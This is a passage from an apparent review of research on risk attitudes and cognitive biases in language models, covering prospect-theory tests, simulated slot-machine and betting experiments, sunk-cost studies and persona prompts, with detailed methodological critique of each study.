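The models fell into two groups. The choices of the leading reasoning models (GPT-5.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) correlated at 0.86 to 1 with always taking the higher-expected-value option, and hardly depended on the order of the options. For conversational models such as GPT-4.1, the correlation was below 0.5, and the order often changed their choices. Neither group closely resembled people. The highest correlation between any leading model's choices and those of the human participants was 0.42, for Claude Haiku 4.5.

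That figure probably understates the resemblance. The 360 people answered six questions each, so a typical version of a question had at most about 20 human answers. With so few, chance alone could easily move the human result by ten percentage points. The researchers also chose gambles on which people were likely to depart from expected value. But sampling error affects every comparison with the human data, so it cannot explain why the models split into two groups.

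Ge and colleagues also report that conversational models reacted to gain and loss framing more than people did. A stronger bias than people's would count against faithful imitation, because a model that predicts what people do should be about as biased as they are. However, the study compared different outcomes, such as winning 5,000 and losing 5,000, whereas framing usually means describing the same outcomes in two ways, as in Tversky and Kahneman's disease problem.

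The scoring formula creates a further problem. If p is the share of choices for option A, the consistency score for a pair is

1 − |p_gain − (1 − p_loss)|

On the second pair, someone who maximises expected value takes the gamble for gains (p = 1) and the certain loss for losses (p = 0), which scores 1. Someone who follows prospect theory takes the certain gain and gambles to avoid the certain loss, which also scores 1. A group that splits evenly both times scores 1 as well. Only a chooser that favours the same option in both versions, such as the certain one, gets a low score.

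The conversational models' low scores mean that they often chose the same option when gains became losses. This departs from prospect theory and so counts against faithful imitation, but it is not an exaggerated form of the human bias. The human group's higher score may partly reflect disagreement among its members, because their choices between losses are almost random under the fitted model.

Bose's experiment with gpt-oss-120B shows exaggeration more clearly. Once the prompt named the framing experiment, the model showed a larger framing effect than people did in both scenarios. This is evidence against accurate imitation, which should not produce a larger effect than the human one. The bias could still have a human origin, because textbooks describe the effect more often than they mention the many participants who did not show it, and a model could learn an exaggerated version from them.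 Training on ratings could then strengthen it.

### Whether mathematical training makes the difference

Ge and colleagues compared open models from the same family to find out what separates the two groups. The pairs included Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-Math-7B, as well as the conversational and reasoning versions of Olmo 3 7B. In each pair, the version with mathematical or reasoning training followed expected value much more closely. They also fitted a decisiveness parameter, which measures how reliably a model picks the option it values more. For gains with stated odds, it was 57 for the conversational Qwen model and 1,000, the maximum allowed, for the mathematical one.

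Olmo 3 provides more detail because its developers released intermediate versions. The reasoning model already had a decisiveness of 1,000 for gains after its first stage of post-training, in which it learned from worked examples. The developers then built the conversational model from that early reasoning model. Decisiveness fell to 309 after further training on conversational examples, and was 215 in the finished conversational model. Two models with the same pretraining can therefore end up in different groups, and later training can weaken a near-perfect habit of maximising expected value.

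Mathematical training may matter mainly because it leads a model to work through a problem before answering. Liu and colleagues found that the choices of GPT-4o, a conversational model, also came close to expected value when it reasoned step by step. A better test is to switch reasoning on and off in the same model.

*The Long Road to the Same Answer* (Kraishan, 2026) did this for Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.1, and compared DeepSeek and Qwen reasoning models with related conversational models. It used 30 short management stories about six biases, including framing, loss aversion and sunk costs. The stories came from the collection that supplied 30 of the 32 biases in the cross-tuning experiment. The reasoning versions were no less biased in any of the four families. On average, the irrelevant detail shifted their answers by 0.03 more on a scale from 0 to 1, but the difference could be due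 to chance. Claude's bias also did not fall as it reasoned for longer, though it rarely used more than about 800 tokens.

Both studies tested GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek-R1. The two models almost always chose the gamble with the higher expected value, yet irrelevant details in a management story still changed their answers. The obvious explanation is that the models can calculate an answer for a gamble with stated odds but not for most of the stories. This fits the results from Payne's scenarios, in which models that reasoned at length did not differ systematically from the others.

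Kraishan also found that most of the biases were reversed. All seven models had negative scores for framing, loss aversion and sunk costs, meaning that they moved away from the human answer. With only five stories per bias, only the framing result (−0.34) was statistically reliable. OLMo and T5 had positive framing scores on stories from the same collection, so newer post-training may have pushed models past neutrality, as Kraishan suggests. But a mistake in the scoring key would also reverse a bias in every model at once, and earlier tests with this collection mostly found biases in the human direction. The reversal needs to be replicated with more stories before it can count as strong evidence.

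### Stated odds and observed odds

If reasoning models choose well because they calculate, they should do worse when the calculation is harder. Ge and colleagues tested this by replacing the stated odds with lists of 20 or 100 past payoffs. For example, a model had to work out what an option was worth from a list in which 100 appeared 15 times and 0 appeared five times.

When shown past payoffs, the leading reasoning models moved only moderately away from expected value. Conversational models moved much further away and became more like people, although the fitted prospect theory predicted their choices poorly. People shown past payoffs moved closer to expected value. The growing resemblance is poor evidence of imitation because the models and the people reacted to the payoffs in opposite ways.

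The smaller open reasoning models were less robust than the leading ones. After the first stage of post-training, the reasoning version of Olmo 3 7B had a decisiveness for gains of 1,000 with stated odds but only 22 with lists of past payoffs. The next stage, which trained it to prefer better answers over worse ones, raised the latter to 1,000. The later stages had no consistent effect across models, so this increase may be specific to one model. Many models also did better with 100 past payoffs than with 20, which suggests that their difficulty with lists was not simply due to limited context length.

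If a model maximises expected value only when the odds are stated, this looks more like a skill than a preference. If it fails to maximise when it has to work out the odds from a list, that is weak evidence that it seeks or avoids risk, because it may have miscalculated which option had the higher average.

### A model trained only on arithmetic

Humanlike patterns can also arise without any text about people's choices. In *Language Models Trained to do Arithmetic Predict Human Risky and Intertemporal Choice*, Zhu, Yan and Griffiths (2024) trained a very small language model, with about 10 million parameters, on a million equations such as 0.5*100=+50. The training data contained no sentences or human decisions. In one version, probabilities and sums of money appeared in the equations about as often as they do in everyday life, as estimated from English phrases about probability and from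 UK bank account payments.

This model never chose between gambles, so the claim that it predicts human choice needs a qualification. For each problem, the researchers extracted the 960 internal numbers with which the network represented the two expected values and their difference. They then fitted a regression from these numbers to the proportion of people who chose each gamble. Human choices played no part in training the network, but they determined how the regression converted its internal numbers into predictions.

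A regression with 960 inputs can fit a great deal by itself, so the controls matter. The table shows how much of the variation in human choices each version explained on problems left out of the fitting:

| Source of the internal numbers | Variation explained |
|---|---|
| Arithmetic with everyday frequencies | 57.7% |
| Arithmetic with all values equally likely | 56.4% |
| Arithmetic with answers removed and signs scrambled | 38.5% |
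| Same network, untrained | 33.1% |
| Llama 3 70B, reading the problems as text | 54.0% |

The untrained network already explained a third of the variation, so the regression accounted for much of the fit. Learning correct arithmetic added about 25 percentage points. Using everyday frequencies instead of equal ones added only about one point, although the researchers emphasise this feature.

An analysis that did not use the human data gives better evidence that the biases have a source other than human choices. Zhu and colleagues compressed the network's representation of each sum and each probability to a single number. In the version trained on everyday frequencies, the resulting curves resembled those of prospect theory, with a λ of 1.4. The other versions showed less of this resemblance. Representing numbers by how often they occur may therefore be enough to produce something like loss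 aversion, without any example of a loss-averse person. However, the everyday frequencies came from human life, and the curves alone do not show that the network has preferences.

Zhu and colleagues suggest that people's departures from expected value may largely be calculation errors. Their network complicates this idea, because it correctly answered about 98% of new problems with everyday numbers while its internal curves remained distorted. Llama 3 shows a similar gap between what it represents and how it chooses. A regression on its internal numbers predicted human choices well, but its own answers to the same problems explained only 14% of the variation in those choices.

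### What origin implies about stability

Knowing where a bias came from helps to predict what will remove it. If conversational models depart from expected value because they do not calculate, training them to calculate should reduce the bias in choices about coin tosses and lotteries but do little when the choice is presented as a story about a failing project. The results for reasoning models fit this prediction. A bias that came from raters' preferences might instead change with different raters, however well the model calculates.

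Cross-tuning changed the training data but not the wording, task or character, so it does not show whether a tendency is a disposition. OLMo's framing effect remained after the swap, but it could still disappear when the model plays an accountant. A tendency acquired late in training is not necessarily superficial. Fine-tuning can give a model a precise attitude to risk that carries over to new portfolios, whereas an attitude copied from the prompt may not last once the prompt is gone.

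The same pretrained model can also yield one assistant that reliably maximises expected value and another whose choice changes when the options swap positions. Any stable attitude to risk therefore belongs to a particular trained version, and researchers have to test that version directly, even if they know exactly what text was used in pretraining.

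## Gambling and sunk costs in repeated decisions

A single lottery question cannot reveal loss chasing, because the model has not yet lost anything. Researchers therefore have models make several gambling or investment decisions in a row and include each result in the next prompt. The money is imaginary and the prompt is the model's only record of a loss, but a bad decision still leaves the model with less to stake in the next round.

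### A slot machine that loses money on average

In *Can Large Language Models Develop Gambling Addiction?*, Lee, Shin and colleagues (2025) gave six models $100 each to play a simulated slot machine. The machine paid three times the stake with 30% probability and otherwise paid nothing, so each dollar staked returned 0.3 × $3 = $0.90 on average. The model could stop after any round and keep its balance. In half of the games every stake was $10, and in the other half the model chose its own stake, from $5 to $100. The NeurIPS 2026 version adds several controls.

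The prompt described a casino and included up to five additions: an instruction to set a target, an instruction to maximise the reward, a hint that a hidden pattern might exist, the payout, and the win rate. Each model played 50 games for every combination of additions under each of the two betting rules, for a total of 3,200 games per model.

| Model | Bankrupt, $10 stake | Bankrupt, free stake | Mean rounds, $10 stake | Mean rounds, free stake |
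|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 0% | 21.3% | 1.8 | 5.5 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0% | 6.3% | 2.6 | 7.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 3.1% | 48.1% | 5.8 | 3.9 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0% | 20.5% | 5.2 | 27.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.4% | 72.3% | 9.0 | 28.5 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0% | 5.4% | 3.8 | 7.7 |

Every model went bankrupt more often when it chose its stakes than when they were fixed at $10, but the two conditions are hard to compare. Losing $100 in $10 stakes takes at least ten bets, and the models usually stopped sooner. A model that chose its stakes could lose everything in one bet. Of Gemini's 769 bankrupt games, 320 ended on a large first bet. Those bets were reckless, but they can't have been loss chasing, because there was no earlier loss to win back.

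The expected loss on this machine is always 10% of the total staked, so no way of choosing stakes can make a profit on average. On average, Claude staked $483 per game and lost $52, close to the expected $48. GPT-4.1-mini staked $82 and lost $7.

Many of the prompts left out the odds, but that alone doesn't seem to explain the bankruptcies. In the four models that Lee and colleagues analysed for this question, bankruptcy when the models could choose their stakes rose from 11.5% with none of the prompt additions to 59% with all five, even though the full set includes both the payout and the win rate. Among prompts with the same number of additions, those that gave both figures had about 5 to 8 percentage points less bankruptcy. But these prompts were also less likely to include the instruction to set a target, which raises bankruptcy, so knowing the odds may have helped less than the 5 to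 8 point difference suggests.

### What the loss-chasing index measures

Lee and colleagues measure loss chasing by the share of its balance that a model stakes. If r is the share in a losing round and r′ is the share in the next round, the loss scores

max(0, (r′ − r)/r)

and the index is the average over all losses that were followed by another bet.

A player who always bets $10 still gets a positive loss-chasing score, because each loss shrinks the balance and so raises the share of it being bet. Losing $10 from a balance of $100 raises that share from 10% to 11.1%, a relative increase of 11.1%. Losing $10 from a balance of $20 raises it from 50% to 100%, a relative increase of 100%. For any constant stake, the score is r/(1 − r), where r is the share bet before the loss, so players who bet a large share of their balance look like loss chasers even if they never change their stake.

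Counting falls in the stake as zero also gives a positive average score to a player whose stakes vary at random. Suppose a player tosses a coin before each round to decide between staking $10 and $20, ignoring all previous results. From one round to the next, the stake doubles a quarter of the time, which scores 100%, and halves a quarter of the time, which scores 0%. The rest of the time it stays the same, which also scores 0%. This player averages 25% even if the balance never changes.

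After a single loss, the share of the balance staked rose by an average of 58% with free stakes and 10% with the fixed $10 stake. A loss shrinks the balance, so a fixed stake becomes a larger share of it even without any chasing, and the 10% rise is about what this effect would produce. With free stakes, the share also rose by 28% after a single win, even though a win enlarges the balance and would make a constant stake a smaller share of it. Random variation or a habit of raising stakes after wins must explain that increase, and random variation would also contribute to the increase after losses.

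Lee and colleagues acknowledge the mechanical rise and interpret the index as a measure of risk exposure after a loss. This is reasonable, because a $10 bet is riskier for a player with $20 than for one with $100. Strictly defined, though, loss chasing means betting more dollars to try to win back the lost money.

The models' written reasons provide some evidence that they were trying to recover losses. After a loss, phrases about recovering money were 5 to 18 percentage points more common in five of the six models when they could choose their stakes. But the count relies on keywords such as "recover" and "win back", so it would also include responses that reject loss chasing. In one published response, GPT-4.1-mini mentions the temptation to recover losses faster with bigger bets and then warns against doing so. Stated feelings may not explain the bets either. In *Persona-Conditioned Risk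 Behavior in Large Language Models* (2026), the emotions that GPT-4.1 reported at a slot machine seemed to follow its decisions rather than precede them.

### Betting again after a loss

Models that choose their own stakes can bet more than models held to a fixed $10, so Lee and colleagues ran a control in which both groups had the same maximum. One group had to stake the maximum every round, and the other could stake any amount up to it. Averaged over GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4.1-mini and Gemini, letting the model choose raised the bankruptcy rate by 7 percentage points at a maximum of $10, 37 at $30, 22 at $50 and 45 at $70. At the $70 maximum, GPT-4o-mini went bankrupt in 40% of games when it could choose its stake, though it staked only about $21 per round, and in none when it had to stake $70.

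These prompts contained all five additions. With the plain prompt, the two GPT models never went bankrupt under either rule, so freedom to choose the stake is not enough by itself to cause bankruptcy.

The researchers then gave Llama one more freedom at a time:

| Betting rule | Bankrupt | Bet again after first loss | Mean stake | Mean rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game sets every stake at $70 | 2% | 18% | $67.80 | 1.0 |
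| Model picks one stake, up to $70, and keeps it | 5% | 45% | $36.60 | 1.9 |
| Model picks a new stake each round, up to $70 | 85% | 100% | $30.90 | 15.9 |
| Model picks a new stake each round, up to $100 | 80% | 100% | $31.10 | 15.1 |

The bankruptcy rate rose from 5% to 85% when the model could revise its stake, while raising the maximum stake from $70 to $100 made little difference. Lee and colleagues conclude that adjustable stakes are dangerous because they let the model choose a new stake after a loss, which is when loss chasing happens.

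The table fits a simpler explanation at least as well, that the model may have kept playing because it could bet less. With a compulsory $70 stake, a model that loses its first bet has $30 left and must either stop or risk all of it. A model that can choose a new stake may continue with $5. The rule with the most bankruptcies also had the lowest average stake, which is consistent with this explanation. Anyone who keeps playing this machine will eventually lose everything, so the bankruptcy rate mostly measures failure to stop.

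Gambling research often defines loss chasing broadly enough to include continuing to play within a session to recover losses, so this may still count. The evidence that models raise their stakes to win money back is much weaker. It would help to test a rule that let the model lower its stake after a loss but never raise it. If the bankruptcy rate stayed near 85%, rising stakes could not be the main cause.

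In another run with a $70 maximum, Lee and colleagues added a statement that the game had a negative expected value and that stopping at once was the best choice by that standard. With free stakes, the statement reduced bankruptcy from 32% to 2% for Gemini, from 15% to zero for Gemma and from 82% to 47% for Llama. The two GPT models had no bankruptcies in this run even without it. Gemini and Gemma seem to have gambled because they didn't apply expected value without a reminder. That can't fully explain Llama's gambling, since it still lost everything in nearly half of its games when given the statement.

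### Targets that reward large bets

In a second task, the models repeatedly chose between leaving the game and making one of three investments. In the version for the two open models, Llama and Gemma, the three investments offered a 50% chance of 1.8 times the stake, a 25% chance of 3.6 times, and a 10% chance of 9 times. Each lost 10% of the stake on average, so preferring one over another is a preference about how widely the results vary.

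Asking the models to set their own goals nearly doubled the bankruptcy rate across the six models, from about 19% to about 36%. It also raised the share of choices going to the most variable investment from 26–32% to 38–42%. Telling the models to maximise the reward had almost no effect on the bankruptcy rate.

A target can make large bets sensible, although Lee and colleagues interpret the effects of goal-setting as part of a failure of self-regulation. Suppose someone at the slot machine has $100 and cares only about reaching $300. Staking everything once succeeds 30% of the time. Staking $10 per round until the balance reaches $300 or zero succeeds only about 8% of the time, because the average loss of 10% applies to many more bets. A model that takes big risks to reach a high target may therefore be choosing well for that target, even though adopting it in a losing game was a mistake.

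Raising the goal during play is harder to defend, because the goal then no longer serves as a stopping point. Counting only explicitly stated goals, models raised them in 25–37% of games with the goal prompt and almost never without it. The low rate without the prompt is partly a result of the design, since a model can't raise a goal it hasn't set.

The models that went bankrupt most often also differed between tasks. Llama had the most bankruptcies at the slot machine when models could choose their stakes, but in the investment task without a goal prompt, its bankruptcy rate was the second lowest, at 7%. Gemini's was the highest, at 51%. The rank correlation between the six models' bankruptcy rates in the two tasks is only about 0.26, which is weak support for a general attitude to risk. However, the order of the options may have contributed to the difference, because the investment menu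 listed the most variable investment first for the two open models and the option to exit first for the other four.

### Copying an example

Reports of other people's choices can change a model's answers to single gambles, so models playing the slot machine might also copy a gambler described in the prompt. Lee and colleagues tested this by adding an example game in which the player either bet cautiously or kept raising the stake. They compared the two examples in GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4.1-mini and Gemini, using the $70 maximum and both fixed and free stakes.

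The example clearly mattered in only one of these six cases. With free stakes, Gemini went bankrupt in 21% of games after the cautious example and 52% after the escalating one. An error in the examples may explain part of that difference. Both overstated the balance after a win by the amount staked, which was $20 in the cautious example and $40 in the escalating one. The larger error made escalation look more profitable than it was.

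The "one in six" figure overstates the evidence against copying. A model with a fixed stake can't copy a player who raises it, so only the three cases with free stakes tested that kind of imitation. In two of these, bankruptcy rose from 4% to 8% and from 0% to 2%, changes that could easily be chance. Llama provides better evidence because, with free stakes, it went bankrupt in 81.5% of games after the cautious example and 82% after the escalating one, so its gambling did not depend on which player it had just read about.

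This makes it unlikely that Llama was continuing a pattern of play from the prompt. But it could still have learned how gamblers behave in pretraining, and the prompt set the task in a casino. One example of 20 or so lines would then add little to what it had already learned about gamblers. An experiment on pretraining data would test that possibility better than another example in the prompt.

### Changing the stakes from inside the model

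If a model has a stable tendency to bet boldly, something inside it should carry that tendency, and changing it should change the bets. Lee and colleagues looked for this in Gemma and Llama:

1. They recorded the model's internal activity, a long list of numbers at each layer of the network, whenever it decided on a stake.
2. They estimated the usual stake for each balance and round number, and subtracted it from the actual stake. This removed the mechanical rise in the staked share as the balance falls.
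3. They averaged the activity in the quarter of rounds with the boldest stakes and subtracted the average for the most cautious quarter. The result is a direction, a pattern of change in the activity.
4. They added or removed this direction in six consecutive layers while the model chose new stakes, and compared the effect of adding it with that of random directions of the same size.

Adding the direction increased both models' bets more than adding the random directions did, although the Llama comparison used only five random directions and the strongest setting. Removing it lowered Gemma's average bet from 6.6% to 2.8% of its balance, and Llama's from 21.1% to 15.9%. The direction therefore causally affects betting. In Gemma, adding it had a slightly larger effect after a loss than after a win.

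The researchers used a second direction to detect bold betting, and adding it did not change the stakes. They conclude that the model uses different directions to carry information about risk and to set the stake. Their appendix weakens that conclusion. When they fitted a detector to the raw activity instead of a simplified version of it, adding its direction raised Gemma's average stake from 3.4% of the balance at the lowest usable setting to 20.6% at the highest. The original detector's direction may therefore have failed to change the stakes because of how they fitted the detector.

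To be evidence of one general attitude, the directions would also have to work in other tasks. The researchers tested directions in Gemma from the slot machine, the investment task and a third game similar to roulette, and one distilled from all three. Seven of the ten main predictions came true, one short of the threshold the researchers had set in advance. The three failures all involved the roulette-like game, where Gemma already chose to spin 82% of the time, so the rate had little room to rise.

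Some of the successful predictions are evidence against a single setting for boldness. The direction that raised Gemma's slot-machine stakes made it choose risky investments less often. The researchers count this as a success because they had predicted it from the angle between the directions, but a generally bolder model should have taken more risk in both tasks. In Llama, the directions from the investment task and the roulette-like game shifted choices the wrong way even in the tasks they came from.

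Steering cannot identify where a tendency came from, because adding the direction would increase the model's bets whether that direction represents a habit of the model or the kind of gambler the model is portraying.

### Learning from the last result

Horowitz and Plonsky (2025), in *LLM Agents Display Human Biases but Exhibit Distinct Learning Patterns*, studied repeated choices without a casino setting or an option to stop. GPT-4o mini, Gemini 1.5 Flash and 110 people chose between two options 100 times. The study did not give them the odds, but after each choice it showed them what both options had paid.

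In one task, option A always gave 0 points, while option B won 1 point nine times out of ten and otherwise lost 10, for an expected value of −0.1. In another, B lost 1 point nine times out of ten and otherwise won 10, for an expected value of +0.1. People chose B 71% of the time in the first task and 28% in the second. They acted as if the rare result mattered less than it should, whereas people give small probabilities too much weight when the probabilities are stated.

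The models' averages looked similar. Gemini chose B 74–85% of the time in the first task and 14–16% in the second, depending on how the prompt presented earlier rounds. GPT-4o mini chose B 82–90% and 33–49% of the time.

However, the order of the models' choices was very different from that of people's. The rule "pick whichever option paid more in the last round" matched 78–91% of the models' choices on average, but only 67% of people's. Because the common result occurs 90% of the time, this rule chooses B in about 90% of rounds in the first task and 10% in the second. It can therefore produce a humanlike average without humanlike judgement of rare events.

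The models' reaction to a large loss was also the opposite of loss chasing. When B lost 10 points, they rarely chose it in the next round, then mostly went back to choosing it as before. People were most likely to choose B three rounds after the loss, and then slowly became more cautious. Horowitz and Plonsky suggest that predicting the next word favours recent information, which would make the pattern a by-product of how language models work. These two models were small and did not reason before answering, so models that can calculate an average from the record may do better.

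This result may differ from the slot machine result because the models had different choices. Here, a model could avoid the risky option for one round and then go back to it, while at the slot machine it could only bet or leave for good. A model's response to a loss thus seems to depend on the alternatives available, and one measure of loss chasing is unlikely to cover both situations.

### A football season with a betting account

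*KellyBench* (Grady, Parker and colleagues, 2026) is a longer and more realistic test of newer models. Five models bet on the 2023–24 English Premier League football season, using historical data, real bookmakers' odds and prediction programs they wrote themselves. Each model played the season five times from the same starting balance, scaled to £100,000. It had to bet on each of about 120 match days, but could bet as little as a penny.

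The name refers to the Kelly criterion, a rule for making a balance grow as fast as possible in the long run. If a bet wins with probability p and pays b in profit per pound staked, the rule says to stake the share

f = p − (1 − p)/b

of the balance. For an even-money bet with a 55% chance of winning, f = 0.55 − 0.45 = 10%. For the slot machine, where a win brings a profit of twice the stake, f = 0.3 − 0.7/2 = −5%, which means not betting at all. When the odds stay the same, someone who follows the rule stakes less money after every loss and scores zero on the loss-chasing index.

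All five models lost money on average, from 8% for GPT-5.4 and 11% for Claude Opus 4.6 to 90% for Kimi K2.5. Six of the 25 runs ended with nothing. The models lost mainly because their predictions were less accurate than the bookmakers' odds, but poor control of stakes added to the losses. In seven runs, the model wrote code for the Kelly rule but never used it when betting. One Kimi run ended with an accidental bet of about £114,000, or 98% of its remaining money, on a single match.

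Some runs of the two best models did the opposite of loss chasing. After several losses, one run of Opus cut its stakes from 25% to 15% of the Kelly amount. A run of GPT-5.4 concluded that it had no advantage over the bookmakers and bet only pennies for the rest of the season. But Grady and colleagues did not test for loss chasing directly, and their instruction to follow a rules-based strategy or face a ban from betting may have suppressed it. The season does show that a model can go bankrupt through bad forecasts or a mistake, without chasing losses.

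### Escalation of commitment

The sunk-cost effect also depends on earlier decisions. *Getting out of the Big-Muddy* (Barkett, Long and Kröger, 2025) adapted a classic business experiment to test for it in OpenAI's reasoning model o4-mini. The model played a financial executive who gave $10 million to one of two divisions. Five years later in the scenario, it read how both had performed and divided another $20 million between them. In other trials, a predecessor had made the first investment. People in the original experiment put the most money into the division funded first when they had chosen it themselves and it was failing.

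o4-mini did the reverse. It gave a failing division an average of $4.65 million when it had made the first investment and $5.18 million when a predecessor had. Successful divisions received more than $14 million in both cases. Responsibility for a bad decision thus made the model slightly less willing to continue, which is hard to explain as imitation of the people in such experiments.

In a second study, the model advised an executive who had a plan. In 500 trials, it never supported putting more money into a failing division. The other results are hard to interpret because Barkett and colleagues describe the same percentages sometimes as support for the executive's plan and sometimes as support for escalation.

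The model escalated more often when two copies of it discussed the decision first. All of these trials involved a failing division and responsibility for the first investment. When the copies were equals, they escalated in 249 of 251 trials (99.2%). When one was the decision-maker and the other an assistant, the rate was 46.2%. In the 500 matching trials where the model decided alone, it never gave the failing division more than $8 million of the $20 million, so the difference is large under any reasonable definition of escalation.

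It is less clear that past spending caused the 99.2% result. Two equal partners may settle on a proposal because both tend to agree with whatever is proposed. Barkett and colleagues did not test pairs of equals on a division with no earlier funding, or on one that was doing well. Without those comparisons, the result shows that discussion changes the model's decisions, but not that it makes sunk costs influence them.

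In the last study, o4-mini played a finance executive who had championed one division for more than two decades, but that division was now declining while its rival gained. The executive's reputation and stock options depended on the declining division. The prompt also described job insecurity, a divorce and a child's college fees. On average, the model gave the declining division 69% of a $50 million budget, and it gave that division at least 60% in more than 97% of trials.

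This is probably not a sunk-cost effect, or at least the study doesn't provide enough evidence to show that it is. Money already spent is a sunk cost, but a salary and the future value of stock options are not. An executive who had joined the company the day before, with the same options and the same bills, would have much the same reason to support the division. The choice may be bad for the company but serve the character's interests, which most people would call a conflict of interest.

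The prompt also asked the model to weigh the decision as a leader facing sunk costs, which points towards the expected behaviour. A proper test would change only the amount already spent, keeping the options, the reputation and the family troubles the same. The result fits imitation in the strict sense fairly well, because the model chose as an executive in that position plausibly would.

Experiments that change only past spending have found little sunk-cost effect. Bose found practically none in gpt-oss-120B and cites another set of tests in which the effect was weak to negligible in all eight models.

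### Dead ends in newer agents

The newest evidence concerns wasted effort rather than money. Xiao and Yu (2026), in *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents*, asked models to answer questions about fictional people and events by searching a small collection of documents. They first gave each model a record of ten earlier search steps that had led nowhere. A control record had the same length and structure but neutral content. They then checked whether the model found a productive line of search within its next 12 actions.

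After the dead-end record, Claude Opus 5 switched to a productive line 15 percentage points less often than after the neutral record. The drop was 8 points for Claude Sonnet 5, 5 for GPT-5.6 Sol, zero for MiniMax M2.5 and 63.5 for Alibaba's Qwen3-Next. Past failure can thus make even recent models less likely to switch to a better approach, though the effect is usually small.

Xiao and Yu also described the same earlier work either as the model's own or as someone else's. This changed the switching rate by no more than 3 points in any model except Qwen3-Next, which switched 8 points less often when the work belonged to someone else. If the models were trying to justify their own decisions or avoid appearing wasteful, they should have switched away from their own work less often than from someone else's.

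More likely, the model followed the names and search terms in the dead-end record, which led in the wrong direction. Language models readily continue a pattern already in the prompt. The neutral record was just as long but contained no such misleading leads.

Models can also persist when nothing has gone wrong. In *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task*, Molinaro, August and colleagues (2026) let five models and 175 people choose which potions to learn to brew in a game. People gradually explored different recipes, while most models either kept repeating one they had already solved or performed poorly. A model that repeats a success has no loss to recover and no wasted investment to justify, so a model that persists after a failure need not be trying to do either.

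## What persona prompts change and what they leave alone

When o4-mini played an executive whose career depended on a declining division, it gave that division most of the budget. It might have closed the division if it had played a newly hired auditor instead. If a model's attitude to risk changes with the character it plays, that attitude may not be the model's own.

On one view, if a single sentence can turn a cautious model into a reckless one, the model is only role-playing, and its caution was the role it plays when nobody assigns it another. On the opposing view, the model's default could be a disposition that instructions override. Similarly, a financial adviser may pick bonds for a retired client and start-up shares for a young one, yet have a personal attitude to risk that guides neither choice.

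Both views predict that choices will follow a clear instruction, so a large effect of a persona prompt favours neither. Where the prompt doesn't specify an attitude to risk, a model with a stable disposition may show its own, whereas a model that is only role-playing would choose whatever suits the character. An attitude that never shows when the model plays other characters would not be a disposition in the strict sense, but it could still be a stable trait of the default assistant.

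### Personas that state an attitude to risk

Wang, Li and Chen (2025), in *Risk Profiling and Modulation for LLMs*, measured how far prompts can shift the risk tolerance of six open models. The models answered a 13-item personal-finance questionnaire, where a score of 18 or lower means low risk tolerance and 33 or higher means high. The researchers wrote five cautious, five neutral and five aggressive prompts and ran each 20 times.

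| Model | Cautious | Neutral | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, pretrained | 21.4 | 27.8 | 31.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, instruction-tuned | 14.7 | 25.6 | 42.2 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, pretrained | 17.9 | 26.9 | 38.2 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, instruction-tuned | 15.9 | 22.7 | 44.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Math 7B | 25.0 | 27.8 | 33.3 |
| DeepSeek-R1 distilled into Llama 8B | 21.5 | 24.9 | 31.4 |

All six models' scores moved in the expected direction. The gap between the cautious and aggressive scores was about 10 points for the pretrained Llama and 27 for the instruction-tuned version. The wider gap may reflect the tuned model following prompts more closely rather than a difference in risk preferences.

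The paper describes the neutral scores as risk-neutral, but they are only average for the scale. One item offers a choice of $1,000 for certain, a 50% chance of $5,000, a 25% chance of $10,000 or a 5% chance of $100,000. The last option has the highest expected value, $5,000, so a risk-neutral person would choose it, and it is scored as the boldest answer.

The prompts also mix role-play with advising clients. One cautious prompt asks the model to play a risk-averse investor, while another asks what it would recommend to a conservative client. A third describes college savings that "absolutely must be there in 15 years", which is a good reason for caution whatever one's attitude to risk. The averages in the table combine all of these prompts.

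Stated attitudes also affect tasks that the persona does not mention. *Do LLM Agents Compromise Like Humans?* (2026) tested eight personas in a game of foraging among predators, where the models had to learn the odds of an attack from experience. It kept three, with risk parameters of 0.33, 0.70 and 1.40, where a lower number means more caution. The human estimate was 0.739. The middle persona's closeness to this figure is weak evidence of humanlike choice, because the researchers selected the three personas for being clearly different, and a wide enough range will usually include one close to the human estimate.

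Models follow assigned risk attitudes more reliably than many other traits. In *AgentPersonaBench* (2026), the median pass rate for risk attitudes was at least 71.4% in surveys, chats, websites and apps, while the rate for food preferences fell from 81.2% in surveys to 49.3% in chats.

It is harder to show that a persona does more than its instructions require. In *Persona-Conditioned Risk Behavior in Large Language Models*, GPT-4.1 played a slot machine 34 times longer as a poor person than as a rich one. The paper argues that this goes beyond the prompt, which told the poor character only to take calculated risks. But the prompt told the rich character to "avoid unnecessary risk", which at a slot machine most obviously means stopping. The characters also started with different balances, so the effect could come from their wealth or their instructions.

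### Prompts compared with further training

Wang, Li and Chen also tried to give models a precise attitude to risk. They used formulas to choose between pairs of lotteries, then tested whether a model would make the same choices on new pairs. Putting up to 40 of a formula's choices in the prompt did not help. The experiments with loss-averse and gain-seeking groups showed that reports of human choices can shift a model's λ, but shifting an average is easier than getting a model to reproduce a formula's choices.

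Fine-tuning worked much better. The more successful method trained each model to prefer a formula's choice over the alternative, and the six models then agreed with the formulas on 84.6% to 98.3% of new lotteries. For prospect theory with a λ of 2.25 and a reference point of 500, agreement was 84.6% to 92.6%. Even that formula itself would have scored only 94.7%, because the researchers added random variation to its choices.

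Wang, Li and Chen conclude that training changes risk attitudes more reliably than prompting does. The comparison is uneven because they tested the cautious and aggressive characters on the questionnaire, while the prompts that failed on lotteries contained example choices. The trained attitude was also fairly narrow, since on a second questionnaire, models trained towards different attitudes differed most about financial risks and less about health, recreation, ethics and social life.

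### Characters described by age, income and city

A prompt can also describe a person without stating an attitude to risk. *Can Large Language Models Capture Human Risk Preferences?* gave GPT-4o and o1-mini the age, gender, education, income and city of real survey respondents and had them answer the same lottery questions. The table shows the estimated risk aversion r, where zero is risk-neutral and higher values mean more caution:

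| City | Respondents | People | GPT-4o | o1-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sydney | 64 | 0.420 | 1.387 | 0.641 |
| Hong Kong | 997 | 0.765 | 1.620 | 0.509 |
| Dhaka | 101 | 0.310 | 0.825 | 0.802 |
| Nanjing | 145 | 0.130 | 0.357 | 0.229 |

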